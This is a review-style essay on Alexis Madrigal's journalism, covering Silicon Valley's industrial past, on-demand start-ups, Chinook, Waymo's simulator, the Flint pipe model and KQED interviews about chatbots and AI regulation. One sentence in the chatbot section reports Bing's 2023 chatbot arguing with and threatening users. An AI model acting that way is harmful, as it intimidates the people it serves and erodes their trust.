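# Alexis Madrigal's journalism and interviews on AI and Silicon Valley

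## Madrigal's career and his essays on Silicon Valley

Alexis Madrigal (born 1982) is an American journalist who lives in Oakland, California, and has covered technology for most of his career. Since 2021 he has co-hosted Forum, a live two-hour weekday call-in programme on the San Francisco public radio station KQED. He hosts the first hour, while Mina Kim hosts the second. In 2026 he and the novelist Robin Sloan made Dream Machines, a KQED podcast series about AI.

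Madrigal is a generalist rather than an AI specialist, and his work is useful mainly for that reason. He had been reporting on science and technology for about fifteen years when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and he lives across the bay from several of the companies that now lead the field. His essays, broadcasts and podcasts are a fairly continuous record of how one well-informed Bay Area journalist came to see AI. He argues a case in the essays, but on Forum he mostly asks questions, which aren't evidence of his own views.

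Four terms come up throughout his work on AI. A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write and converse. Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, sound or code. An AI lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. AI risk means the possible harms of AI, including lost jobs, misuse and the loss of human control over AI.

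### Career

Madrigal covered science and energy for Wired.com from 2007 to 2010, then joined The Atlantic as the senior editor in charge of its website's technology section. In July 2014 it made him deputy editor of the whole site, a new post that, as Adweek reported in *The Atlantic Names Alexis Madrigal Deputy Editor of TheAtlantic.com*, also put him in charge of social media and newsletters. Sources describe these roles differently. KQED, announcing his appointment to Forum, listed him as a senior editor from 2010 to 2014, while Chris Roush, in *Madrigal returns to The Atlantic to cover tech and business*, gave his titles as technology editor and later deputy editor.

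He left within four months. Poynter (2014) reported that he would start on 3 November as Silicon Valley bureau chief at Fusion, a television and web venture for younger audiences. He became Fusion's editor-in-chief the next year and later stepped down to editor-at-large, which, according to Media Moves, left him free to write about technology, housing and trade. KQED's announcement lists him as editor-in-chief from 2014 to 2017, although he held three different jobs in that period. In 2017 he made Containers, an eight-part podcast about shipping and automation, and returned to The Atlantic as a staff writer.

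In March 2020 he co-founded the COVID Tracking Project, where about 400 people, mostly volunteers, compiled and published data on the American outbreak. Both the Trump and Biden administrations used the data. He joined Forum on 21 June 2021, taking over the hour Michael Krasny had hosted before retiring, and stayed on at The Atlantic as a contributing writer.

### The Valley of 1983

Madrigal's *Not Even Silicon Valley Escapes History*, published in The Atlantic in July 2013, came out of a project to map an old guidebook to the Valley. Richard E. Schmieder published the guidebook in 1983, after driving 6,000 miles to gather over a thousand addresses, from company headquarters to hotels. Thirty years later, Madrigal found a copy in Berkeley's library system and turned it into a map with his colleague Philip Bump.

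The map shows a factory district. Until the mid-1980s, Apple, Atari, Fairchild, Hewlett-Packard, Intel and hundreds of other companies made their products in the Valley. Madrigal cites a regional government report that Santa Clara County added 203,000 manufacturing jobs between 1964 and 1984, 85 per cent of them in high technology. Then Japanese competition and globalisation moved chip production to East Asia. Apple was still near where Schmieder had found it, across the road from its old headquarters, but most of its neighbours were gone, including Tymshare, Four-Phase Systems and International Memories.

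Madrigal averaged the coordinates of every address to find the centre of Silicon Valley in 1983. The point fell in Sunnyvale, on the site of the former headquarters of the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), where a self-storage warehouse now stood. The average was a crude measure because it counted restaurants as heavily as chip plants, but it gave him a place to visit.

Madrigal drove down and walked around the block. He passed a hardware superstore, a strip club, several empty office buildings, the North American headquarters of the Taiwanese chip foundry UMC, a school of Chinese medicine, a community biotech laboratory, a Chinese evangelical seminary and a climbing gym. Geoffrey Taylor, who managed the storage business, told him that about three-quarters of the customers were engineers passing through for jobs at tech companies, nearly all of them from India and East Asia. Taylor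 also mentioned that Madrigal was standing on a Superfund site, land in the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste.

Much of *Not Even Silicon Valley Escapes History* explains how the area's soil and water became contaminated, which Madrigal traces to how its factories were meant to look. The Stanford Industrial Park, founded in 1951, set the style for high-tech manufacturing with factories that resembled a university campus. Citing the environmental historian Aaron Sachs, Madrigal writes that the park's building codes required companies to hide their smokestacks, ducts and storage tanks. Companies put the tanks underground, where nobody could see them leak. In 1981 people in south San Jose discovered that they had been drinking water contaminated by the nearby Fairchild and IBM plants. Officials then checked the rest of the south Bay, which had 96 underground tanks, and eventually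 established that 75 of them had polluted the surrounding soil or water. No level of government had regulated such tanks before the leaks were discovered. The industry had regulated itself, using methods Madrigal calls "recklessly, absurdly ineffective".

Other sites were worse than AMD's, where the main contaminant, the solvent trichloroethene, reached shallow groundwater but not the public supply. Clean-up crews had pumped out and treated 231 million gallons of water by 2008, and from 2005 AMD also fed molasses into the ground to nourish microbes that break the solvent down. Solvent concentrations fell by 90 per cent. Max Shahbacian, the state official in charge, told Madrigal that some of the remaining solvent had stuck to the clay or drifted off site and could not be captured.

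Madrigal concludes that Silicon Valley is "a post-industrial landscape", and that a coal mine or the Port of Oakland resembles it no less than Google's campus does. Industrialists, regulators and planners sacrificed the land to create the computer industry, and later arrivals built over the damage and forgot it. The tank survey supports this conclusion much better than the walk does, because it covered the entire south Bay rather than one block. In 2026, Madrigal again compared a new boom, this one in AI, with an earlier one.

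### What he asks of technology critics

The 1983 essay follows an approach to journalism that Madrigal had already described. In December 2012 he summed up The Atlantic's technology coverage as "a project to place people in the center of the story of technology", by which he meant users and citizens as well as inventors. The following March he applied this idea in a review of *To Save Everything, Click Here* by Evgeny Morozov, the best-known critic of the belief that technology can solve every problem. Madrigal wrote that "examining ideology is important" but "so is understanding practice", and objected that the book attacked the ideology of self-tracking devices without a working account of how anyone used them.

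Both passages appear in a report on technology criticism that Sara Watson wrote for the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. The Columbia Journalism Review published it in 2016. Watson also interviewed Madrigal, who was then running Fusion. He told her that smartphones had ended the admiring style of technology reporting, which he called "hagiography", because readers who spent sixteen hours a day with technology knew from experience that it did not bring only good things. After Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance, he said, "a general pall came over technology reporting". In his view, the field then recovered, and reporters became more interested in technology's social and political role than in technology for its own sake.

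Madrigal told Watson that at heart he was "more an aughts blogger" than a pure journalist, somebody who had a thought and then did the reporting around it. With this method, the initial idea can steer the reporting. Robinson Meyer, a colleague from The Atlantic, pointed Watson to "Stock and Flow", a 2010 blog post by Robin Sloan about balancing quick posts against work that lasts, and said it was explicitly about Madrigal. Sloan and Madrigal made Dream Machines together sixteen years later.

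When asked what sort of criticism does any good, Madrigal listed several kinds of people he thinks are needed, in the chapter the Tow Center titled *A Diverse Technology Discourse*: radicals who oppose technology and capitalism outright, employees "just barely more ethical than the next person", writers who hold companies to the country's professed ethical standards, and reporters with no interest in ideology who expose wrongdoing. He described himself as "just one lever". Morozov had reached a much bleaker view, that technology criticism cut off from real political struggle only props up the status quo. Madrigal's list doesn't really answer him, because it leaves open which of these people, if any, change what companies do.

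### "Uber for X"

By 2019 Madrigal was less even-handed, at least about one generation of start-ups. Uber, founded in March 2009, had inspired dozens of companies that pitched themselves as "Uber for" laundry, groceries, dog walking or cookies. Each recruited workers, found customers who wanted chores done, and connected the two by phone. For *The Servant Economy* (2019), published in The Atlantic that March, Madrigal built a spreadsheet of 105 such companies founded in the United States, which had together raised $7.4 billion in venture capital. He drew the names from published lists, old news stories and the business database Crunchbase, and did not claim to have found them all.

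Four of the 105 start-ups had become "unicorns", worth more than $1 billion each: DoorDash, Grubhub, Instacart and Postmates, all delivery companies. Twenty-eight had closed, 19 had sold themselves to other companies, and 53 were still operating, ranging from promising to barely functioning. (These figures add up to 104, one short of his total.) The unicorns had raised about $1 billion each on average, so the four received more than half of the money in the sample. Google, by comparison, raised $36.1 million before it went public.

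Madrigal attributes the difference to the way the companies grow. A software company can rent more computers, while an on-demand company has to open in one city after another. The ideas were also easy to copy. He counted eight companies like Uber for doctors, six for alcohol and five for laundry. To outgrow its rivals, a company had to both charge customers less and pay workers more, and investors covered the gap. Most of the companies were therefore losing money, including some that had raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

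Hundreds of thousands of workers, he writes, had arrangements that were "more than a gig but less than a job". Even with investors subsidising the business, they usually earned close to the minimum wage after expenses, and few had the security of employment. The platform was also a middleman that controlled their relationship with customers. Madrigal expected it to take a bigger cut eventually, as he thought Uber had already done with its drivers.

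Madrigal places the apps in the longer history of domestic service. Servants were common in American life well into the twentieth century and became much rarer when incomes drew closer together around the Second World War. As incomes pulled apart again, one group had money to spend on chores and another needed the work, and the apps connected them. He calls the two classes "the demanding and the on-demand". In a summary he admits is unkind, he says venture capitalists had paid to create platforms for badly paid work that supplied servants to the rich and put everyone involved under more surveillance. Customers mostly gained a little convenience, since people could already hire a dog walker from a notice in a coffee shop. He concludes less harshly that the trade-off for society "seems as likely to fall in the red as in the black".

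The spreadsheet supports Madrigal's claims about the companies but not those about the workers, for whom he gives no wage figures and quotes no driver, cleaner or courier. Six years earlier, he had criticized Morozov for a similar fault, writing confidently about a technology while leaving out the people who use it. Dog walking is also a convenient example for arguing that customers gained little. Madrigal concedes that Uber and Lyft are large enough to begin changing how cities work.

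### *The Pacific Circuit*

Madrigal's second book, *The Pacific Circuit*, came out in March 2025 and discusses the port he had mentioned in passing in 2013. The "circuit" is the system that carries goods made in Asia to American buyers through the big West Coast ports, especially Oakland. Kirkus Reviews quotes his description of it as a "vast, powerful, opaque cultural structure".

The argument begins with the shipping container, which grew out of wartime need. A container is a steel box of standard size that a crane can move from a ship to a lorry or train without unpacking. Once goods could cross the ocean that cheaply, American companies could have them made wherever labour cost least. Madrigal describes the result as a marriage of American capital and corporate know-how with Asian labour and technical skill. The 1983 essay told how chip-making left Sunnyvale for East Asia, and the book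 follows the goods coming back. Silicon Valley companies no longer needed factories nearby to grow rich from manufactured goods, and in Madrigal's account they came to control much of the system that moves those goods. The claim that they control the system is stronger than the claim that they profit from it, and it most needs proof because the system also depends on shipping lines, retailers and governments.

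The people who lived beside the port were harmed. Publishers Weekly describes Madrigal's book *The Pacific Circuit* as a history of how Oakland's mostly Black, working-class residents saw their welfare "sacrificed". It took that word from Madrigal, who had used it in 2013 to describe the land under the chip plants.

The most substantial review, by William Deverell in Alta Journal (2025), dwells on the problem of scale, since Madrigal builds his history of global capitalism on the life of a single person. Deverell considers this very hard to do and thinks Madrigal does it well. He admires how the local and global stories illuminate each other, and credits Madrigal with a talent for "holding the whole thing together". Publishers Weekly called the book "sprawling" but also found it eye-opening. 48 Hills (2025), a San Francisco news site, was more impressed by the neighbours, who responded to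 the port's expansion by organising and building coalitions.

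## Reporting on AI systems before ChatGPT

Between 2014 and 2019, Madrigal wrote four articles for The Atlantic about programs that each did a single job: sorting films, playing checkers, driving a car, and predicting where lead pipes lay. None of the programs could write or converse, as large language models later could. In all four articles, he wrote at length about the people who built the software, supplied its data or decided whether to use it.

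*How Netflix Reverse Engineered Hollywood* (2014) grew out of Madrigal's curiosity about how many categories Netflix used to recommend films, some as narrow as Understated Romantic Road Trip Movies. A friend pointed out that the categories' web addresses were numbered in order, so he wrote a script to go through them and copy each title. After more than 20 hours it had collected 76,897, as he recounts in a radio version, *Netflix Built Its Microgenres By Staring Into The American Soul* (2014). Todd Yellin, a Netflix executive, had paid aspiring screenwriters to watch films and rate their romance, gore, quirkiness and even how the plot resolved. An algorithm then combined these tags into category names in a set order, which Newser's *Netflix Has 77K Movie Genres* lists as region, adjectives and genre, followed by details such as setting and period. Raymond Burr, the star of Perry Mason, had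 the most categories of any actor, ahead of Bruce Willis with 17, and even Yellin could not explain why. Madrigal concluded that only some of the system's logic "feels human". Two years later, The Christian Science Monitor's *How to unlock the mystery of Netflix genres* still relied on his count.

### Chinook and Marion Tinsley

Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, took up checkers in 1989 after realising that his chess program would never be the world's best. The top checkers player was Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor and lay minister. In *How Checkers Was Solved*, published in July 2017, Madrigal writes that Tinsley lost five games and no matches between 1950 and 1990. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* reports only three tournament losses.

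Schaeffer's program, Chinook, had two ways of finding a move. Near the end of a game it could look up the answer, because Schaeffer's team had computed every position with six or fewer pieces, and later did the same for seven and eight. They could not do this for the whole game, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ possibilities. With more pieces on the board, Chinook searched ahead, at first 14 or 15 moves, and scored the positions it reached. These scores were estimates, so a move could look good as far as the program searched and still lose the game.

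In 1991, Tinsley came to Edmonton for some friendly games against Chinook. They drew the first nine. In the tenth, Chinook, searching 16 or 17 moves ahead, chose a move that it scored as slightly favourable. Tinsley immediately told Schaeffer, "You're gonna regret that," and went on to win. Schaeffer still cannot say how Tinsley knew. He later ran simulations and found that the move did lose against perfect play, but that a player would have to look 64 moves ahead to see it.

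Tinsley and Chinook played for the world title in London in 1992. Tinsley won the fifth game, but Chinook won the eighth and the sixteenth, and no living player had beaten him twice. Then an error in the program forced Schaeffer's team to resign a game, which levelled the score, and Tinsley went on to win the match. They drew the first six games of their rematch in Boston in 1994. Tinsley, who had been in pain for days, then learned he had a lump on his pancreas. He withdrew, and died seven months later. His withdrawal made Chinook the first program to win a human world championship.

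Schaeffer then set out to solve the game. He extended the endgame database to every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion of them, while a separate search worked forward from the start of the game until it reached positions in the database. Serious matches begin from one of about 300 approved openings, and his team needed to solve only 19 of them. In July 2007 the team published a proof in Science that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. A human can now do no better than tie the program, as The Wilson Quarterly's *The Checkers Terminator* explains.

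Schaeffer thinks the proof also settles his contest with Tinsley. "We would have beaten Tinsley because he was only almost perfect," he told Madrigal, who largely accepts this and writes that solving the game was the only way to prove it. But the proof shows only that a perfect program never loses, and the Chinook that Tinsley faced in Boston wasn't perfect. Even a perfect program wins only if its opponent makes a mistake, and Tinsley lost so rarely that he might well have drawn every game.

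Madrigal also places Chinook in the history of machine learning, in which programs improve from data or experience rather than only following rules a programmer wrote. Arthur Samuel of IBM began experimenting with a checkers program in the 1950s. It stored positions it had encountered and avoided choices that had turned out badly. Madrigal argues that Samuel had the right ideas but lacked the computing power and data to make them work. That account of Samuel is fair, but Chinook is an odd successor to his work. Schaeffer started from Samuel's work, found he could not use the same approach, and built a program that, as Madrigal describes it, mostly searched and looked things up.

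The article is more convincing about Schaeffer and Tinsley themselves. Newspapers had covered the matches as man against machine, but both men saw a contest between two people who had each prepared an instrument. Schaeffer told Madrigal that he had been too obsessed to appreciate Tinsley's friendship and was disappointed in himself, and he still hoped to visit Tinsley's grave.

### Waymo's roundabout

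A month later, The Atlantic published *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars*. Madrigal was the first journalist to see the simulation software in use at Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. He explains the company's training system by following a single roundabout through it.

Waymo's cars could already handle single-lane roundabouts, but at a multi-lane one in Austin, Texas, the car couldn't cope with the speed and complexity of the traffic. Waymo responded by building a two-lane copy at Castle, a former air force base in California's Central Valley, where it had laid out streets, driveways and junctions with almost no buildings. Steph Villegas, the person most responsible for the site, had joined the company as a test driver. She and a few other drivers had started by staging awkward situations in a concert venue's car park, with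 a truckload of props such as dummies, tricycles and fake plants.

At Castle, assistants known as "foxes" drove, cycled and walked in front of the cars to create the situations that engineers wanted to test. Madrigal rode in a van while a fox cut in front of it at 45 miles an hour. He was impressed that the van braked hard but smoothly. The team wanted a situation that required harder braking, so the fox kept cutting in from different angles.

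The cars' sensors recorded enough of each run for Waymo to rebuild it in Carcraft, a simulator named after the game World of Warcraft. Its creator, James Stout, had first used it to replay moments when a human driver had taken over, to see what the car would have done. By 2017 engineers could load a recording of the Castle roundabout and test the driving software with whatever traffic they liked. They set a range for each detail, such as a car's speed or arrival time, and Carcraft ran all the combinations, a process Waymo called "fuzzing". A four-way stop near Phoenix produced 800 scenarios, and a single manoeuvre on the roundabout, such as one car cutting off another, could produce thousands. Engineers looked for runs in which the car got stuck, took too long to decide or braked badly. They then fixed the software and loaded it back into the real cars, and further driving revealed new problems.

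At any moment, 25,000 virtual cars were driving in Waymo's Carcraft simulator, covering 8 million miles a day. Madrigal reports that Waymo logged 2.5 billion virtual miles in 2016, against a little over 3 million on public roads. Waymo chose difficult situations to simulate and left out dull motorway commuting. Dmitri Dolgov, then its vice president of engineering, said that a cycle of changing and testing the software had once taken weeks and now took minutes.

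Madrigal goes too far when he writes that, for the software, driving in simulation "is the same as making decisions out there in the real world". He had just explained that most simulations skipped object recognition. In those runs, Carcraft supplied the information that a pedestrian was ahead, so they tested how the car would respond but not whether it would detect the pedestrian.

To show progress on real roads, Madrigal cited Waymo's disengagements, California's term for times when the software or its test driver had to end autonomous driving. Waymo reported 124 over 635,868 miles in the year to November 2016, or about one every 5,000 miles. For the year before, Madrigal gives 272 over 424,331 miles and calls that one every 890 miles, but his own totals work out at one every 1,560. By those totals, the distance between disengagements roughly tripled, a smaller improvement than his comparison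 suggests. Among the outsiders he consulted, Huei Peng, who ran a self-driving laboratory at the University of Michigan, thought Waymo was far ahead in full autonomy, while Chris Gerdes of Stanford said that rivals were catching up and that Waymo's simulation no longer looked so unusual.

Madrigal concluded that Waymo had more or less mastered the technical skill of driving and was now working on driving as "a human social activity", which meant learning to drive normally as well as legally. He thought this depended on people like Villegas, who had spent years in the cars and knew which situations would be difficult for them. He also suggested, without evidence, that the cars might come to understand people in return.

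Waymo has since become a large taxi service. According to its safety analysis, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The analysis estimates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. This is the company's own analysis, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require, and Waymo publishes the data. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that the cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Austin was the only one of the four cities where Waymo did worse than human drivers. Waymo's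 analysis, which covers later driving and counts only crashes with injuries, now shows an 84 per cent reduction there.

Waymo left freeways out of its human benchmark, so neither the 82 nor the 95 per cent figure establishes how safe its cars are there. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, KQED reported in *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions in the Highway 101 incident and that it was working with the state to resume service, Paoletto reported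 in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

The incident with the patrol officers fits Madrigal's distinction quite well, since a driver has to understand what the officers are doing as well as steer around other vehicles. The construction closures are harder to explain that way. In 2017 Madrigal asked Dolgov about oil slicks, blown tyres and other oddities, and Dolgov answered that it might be better to test some of these physically than to simulate them. Waymo has since changed its simulator. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, generates the camera and laser images a car would receive, and the company says it can create situations its fleet has never met. Waymo was already using the model when its cars drove into the closure near Burlingame.

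### Lead pipes in Flint

In April 2014 an emergency manager appointed by Michigan's governor switched the water supply of Flint, a poor former car-making city, to the Flint River without the right corrosion controls. Lead from old pipes got into the drinking water. The city later began replacing the pipes to people's homes, but it did not know which were lead. Its records were incomplete and often wrong, and digging up a pipe cost at least $2,500.

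Madrigal's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) describes how Jacob Abernethy, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, and Eric Schwartz of the University of Michigan tried to find the city's lead pipes with a team of volunteers and some money from Google. Their model combined the city's information about each property with the results of earlier digs to estimate the probability that an address had a lead pipe. A home's age, value and location mattered most. The team added the results of each new dig to the model, which improved it.

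Crews had dug up pipes at only 36 homes by March 2016, and they kept choosing places where they expected to find lead, so a model trained on those digs would overestimate the amount of lead elsewhere. The researchers therefore asked for checks across the whole city by "hydrovacing", which exposes a pipe with jets of water and cost $300 or less. Those results allowed the model to distinguish between areas of the city more accurately.

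In late 2017 the city gave a $5 million contract to AECOM, a large engineering firm, which stopped using the model's predictions. The share of digs that found hazardous pipes, either lead or galvanised steel, fell from 70 to 15 per cent.

| Period and area | Homes checked | Hazardous pipes found | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole city, to the end of 2017 | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70% |
| Whole city, 2018 to mid-December | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% |
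| Fifth Ward, January to August 2018 | 163 | 156 | 96% |
| Second Ward, January to August 2018 | 1,220 | 46 | 4% |

Some of the change resulted from a poor handover. AECOM was supposed to take over in October 2017 but did not sign its contract until 28 December, and by then the previous team had left. Schwartz said in a court declaration that he sent five emails to AECOM's project manager, Alan Wong, between January and May 2018 and received no answer. Wong told Madrigal that his company had only a "heat map" of the city, but Schwartz said his team had offered its full database, with a score for every address.

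The rest was due to city policy. Mayor Karen Weaver wanted crews to work in every ward, and Wong said the administration did not want to explain to a council member why nothing was happening in their district. Weaver also wanted crews to dig at every house on the blocks they chose, because residents complained when a crew did a neighbour's house and skipped theirs. Hydrovacing makes a smaller hole than full excavation and can miss some of the metal, and workers later found lead in pipes that had seemed to be copper. Weaver then switched to full excavation, which she said gave people "a 100 percent guarantee". Skipping a house would have meant asking its owners to trust a computer model, and Wong did not think they would.

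This is a serious argument in a city where official decisions had contaminated the water. Even a very low probability that a pipe is unsafe doesn't give a resident the certainty of an inspection. Weaver also told Madrigal that the programme was a year ahead of schedule and under budget, and by then 18,786 families knew that their pipes were safe. But Madrigal quotes no resident who distrusted the model, and Water Online (2019) describes a council meeting where a resident named Arthur Woodson complained, "They should've been using the model."

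Madrigal points out that the earlier crews had worked in the areas with the most lead, and that the city had fewer lead pipes than early estimates suggested, so the fall from 70 to 15 per cent is not a reliable measure of the software's effect. The figures for individual wards are better evidence. The model predicted that about 80 per cent of digs in the Fifth Ward would find lead, and the actual share was higher. Yet AECOM dug least there and most in the two wards where the model predicted the least lead.

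Madrigal accepts that the officials acted in good faith, but thinks their decision left people with lead pipes for longer than necessary. He writes that continuing the 2017 approach "might have pulled nearly all the remaining lead" out of the ground in 2018. Schwartz estimated that 4,964 to 6,119 homes still had hazardous pipes. Adding the 1,567 found that year gives roughly 6,500 to 7,700. At the old success rate, 10,531 digs would have found about 7,400, so removing nearly all of them was possible. But the rate would probably have dropped as crews ran out of the most likely addresses, and replacing a pipe takes more work than finding copper and filling in the hole.

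When the article appeared in January 2019, the state was threatening to stop reimbursing the city, and the parties to a lawsuit over the programme were negotiating a return to the model. AECOM's renewed contract seemed to include the model. In July 2025, Michigan told a federal court that Flint had finished the pipe replacements required by its legal settlement.

### Software and the people around it

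Madrigal tends to look for causes in what people did, and his Flint reporting best shows why that is useful. The model kept making useful predictions after AECOM took over, so the software was not the reason crews found so little lead. An article only about how the model worked would have missed the story, which was about a late contract, unanswered emails and a mayor who had to face the neighbours.

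The same habit makes him less curious about how software fails. Chinook's error in 1992 may have lost Schaeffer the match, yet Madrigal says only that Schaeffer finds it too painful to describe. At Waymo, he treats the car's trouble with the Austin roundabout mainly as the start of a training exercise. He interviews employees, academics, an investor and an insurance executive, but nobody who shared the road with the cars. He explains very well how Waymo's staff found situations for the cars to practise, but gives readers much less help in judging which mistakes the cars would still make afterwards.

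## Interviews about chatbots, AI companies and AI risk

Madrigal has interviewed people about AI on the radio and on stage. At the Aspen Ideas Festival, he talked with Danny Hillis about thinking machines and with Amy Webb about the nine companies she saw controlling AI. Hillis, an engineer, co-founded the company Thinking Machines in 1983 to build computers from thousands of simple processors working at once. Webb, a technology forecaster, listed the nine companies in her 2019 book, *The Big Nine*: Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft in the United States, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent in China. She thought that the American companies were too eager to please investors and that the Chinese companies answered to their government.

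Webb's list does not include OpenAI or Anthropic. But Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions in Anthropic, so her warning about concentrated power has proved more accurate than her list.

### The chatbots of early 2023

On 3 March 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, Forum spent an hour on chatbots. Microsoft had just added an experimental one to its search engine, Bing. KQED's *How to Wrap Our Heads Around These New Shockingly Fluent Chatbots* presented the problem as one of human psychology, because people find it hard to imagine anything mastering language without great intelligence. The guests were the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, the software developer Simon Willison, and Claire Leibowicz, who ran the work on AI and media at Partnership on AI, a non-profit that writes ethics guidelines with companies and campaigners.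 Willison named Madrigal as the host in a blog post with the same title. KQED posted a summary but no transcript, so the best written guide to the guests' views is what they wrote that spring. Their writing does not record what Madrigal and the callers asked them.

Chiang had just published an essay in The New Yorker, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, which begins with a photocopier error at a German construction company. In 2013, workers there copied a house plan with three rooms of different sizes, but the copy labeled all three with the same area. To save memory, the photocopier stored a single version of patches that looked alike, and it had used one label for all three rooms. The copy was sharp, so nobody had an obvious reason to doubt it.

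Chiang thought a large language model treated the web in a similar way. It can't store all its training text word for word, so it keeps a compressed version and fills the gaps with plausible guesses. On this view, a hallucination (a false statement presented as fact) is the same kind of fault as the wrong room sizes, and a reader can catch it only by checking the original. Chiang also argued that paraphrasing misleads people because it makes the program look like a student who has understood the lesson, whereas exact quotation would make it look like a search engine.

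He acknowledged that compression could lead to understanding. For example, the best way to compress a million worked sums is to discover the rules of arithmetic and throw the sums away. The models of the time got small sums right but often failed on large ones, so he concluded that they hadn't discovered the rules. He also suggested judging a model by whether its maker would train the next model on its output.

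Later models have done well on both tests. They can do the long sums, and labs now routinely include model-written text in their training data. Coding is a harder case for Chiang, because a coding program can read a company's private software, which no copy of the web contains, find where a new feature belongs and write it. This overturns his verdict on what the models had learned more than his analogy, since he had said that good enough compression would require understanding. His account of why false statements are so hard to spot is still useful.

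Chiang had not changed his mind by November 2023, when he told a Seattle audience that he felt "confident that they're not thinking", GeekWire reported. Better results alone can't settle that, because his claim was about what the programs are, not how well they perform. He also discussed AI polluting the internet on a podcast from The New Republic. In the essay he had compared this to making photocopies of photocopies. Labs' use of model-written text doesn't remove that worry, because labs can choose their training data, while people searching the web have to take what is there.

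Willison wrote about language models as a programmer who used them. In February 2023 he had collected examples of Bing's chatbot arguing with users and threatening them, and explained that a program that predicts likely words has no separate check on whether they are true. A month after the Forum hour, he proposed thinking of a language model as a "calculator for words". He recommended giving it text to summarise, rewrite or answer questions about, and warned against relying on it for facts. Chatbots can now search the web before they answer, so the warning is less absolute, but his advice to supply the text has held up well.

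Leibowicz was working on what people would make with generative AI. That same week, Partnership on AI published guidelines for synthetic media, which are pictures, sound and video generated or altered by a computer. It asked companies to tell audiences when material was synthetic and to get consent from the people shown. OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC were among the first to sign up. The guidelines were voluntary and did little about written text, which had made ChatGPT famous.

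### An interview with a voice clone

Many of Forum's episode pages don't name a host, including those for two AI programmes from August 2024. Madrigal probably hosted both, since KQED credits him as the author of the pages and both programmes aired at 9 a.m., the hour he normally hosts.

On 8 August the guest was Evan Ratliff, an investigative journalist who had cloned his voice for the podcast Shell Game. The clone could answer his calls, hold conversations and do parts of his job. When Ratliff's clones began talking to each other, they made up a new life for him. KQED promised listeners an interview with both Ratliff and the clone.

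The invented life is another example of hallucination, this time in a voice that Ratliff's friends would recognise. The case also shows why Leibowicz's guidelines asked for disclosure as well as consent. Ratliff had agreed to the cloning, but a person who rang him might not know that a program had answered.

### California's AI safety bill

Three weeks later, KQED's Forum aired *California Legislature Passes Controversial AI Bill*, on the morning after the California Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024. The bill, by the San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener, would regulate the largest AI models. It required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, a way to shut down a model that went wrong, and protection for whistleblowers. According to the Los Angeles Times article *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), developers would also have to send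 their safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could hold them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Forum's summary listed misinformation among the dangers the bill addressed, along with cyberattacks and new biological weapons. That was probably too broad, since KQED's newsroom described the safeguards that same day as being against attacks on critical infrastructure and against chemical, nuclear and biological weapons.

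The listed guests were reporters Rachael Myrow of KQED, Cecilia Kang of The New York Times and Shirin Ghaffary of Bloomberg. There is no transcript of their conversation with Madrigal, but KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024) describes the dispute they were there to discuss.

Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, thought the bill made a basic mistake by regulating the technology instead of harmful uses of it. He expected it to discourage developers from releasing open models, which anyone can download and study, so researchers would find fewer problems and AI would become less safe. Other critics feared that the threat of legal action would stop big companies from sharing software with smaller ones. The $100 million threshold only partly addresses this concern, because a start-up exempt from the law may still depend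 on a larger company's model.

Wiener replied that innovation and safety "are not mutually exclusive". Nathan Calvin, of the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that start-ups would benefit from clear rules for the companies whose systems they built on. Elon Musk also supported the bill, though he called this a tough decision. He compared the bill to the regulation of any other risky product.

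Wiener had already made concessions. Anthropic had told him in July that it could not support the bill without changes, and he removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe happened. He also dropped a planned state office for continuous oversight. The first change matters a good deal because a lawsuit filed after a catastrophe can punish a company but can't undo the damage.

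The former House speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed" on Forum that same day. According to the episode list in LanguaTalk's *KQED's Forum*, she appeared in a separate hour about her book, not in Madrigal's programme on the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as KQED's *Can California Still Lead on AI Regulation Following Newsom’s Veto* recounts. In 2025 he signed a narrower transparency law, which KQED described in a headline as "tailored to meet tech industry tastes".

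### "Human things" and "computer things"

Madrigal gave his own opinion of AI much more directly on 26 February 2026, at the start of KQED's *AI is Changing Fast. How Are You Using It Now?* He told listeners he understood why many of them were deeply sceptical. They distrusted the companies' motives, worried about the environment and believed big technology firms were forcing the tools on people. He sympathised with many of these concerns, and said he had covered technology for too long to assume that AI would be harmless or "even necessarily a net good". But he also thought many people outside the industry had an outdated idea of what the tools could do.

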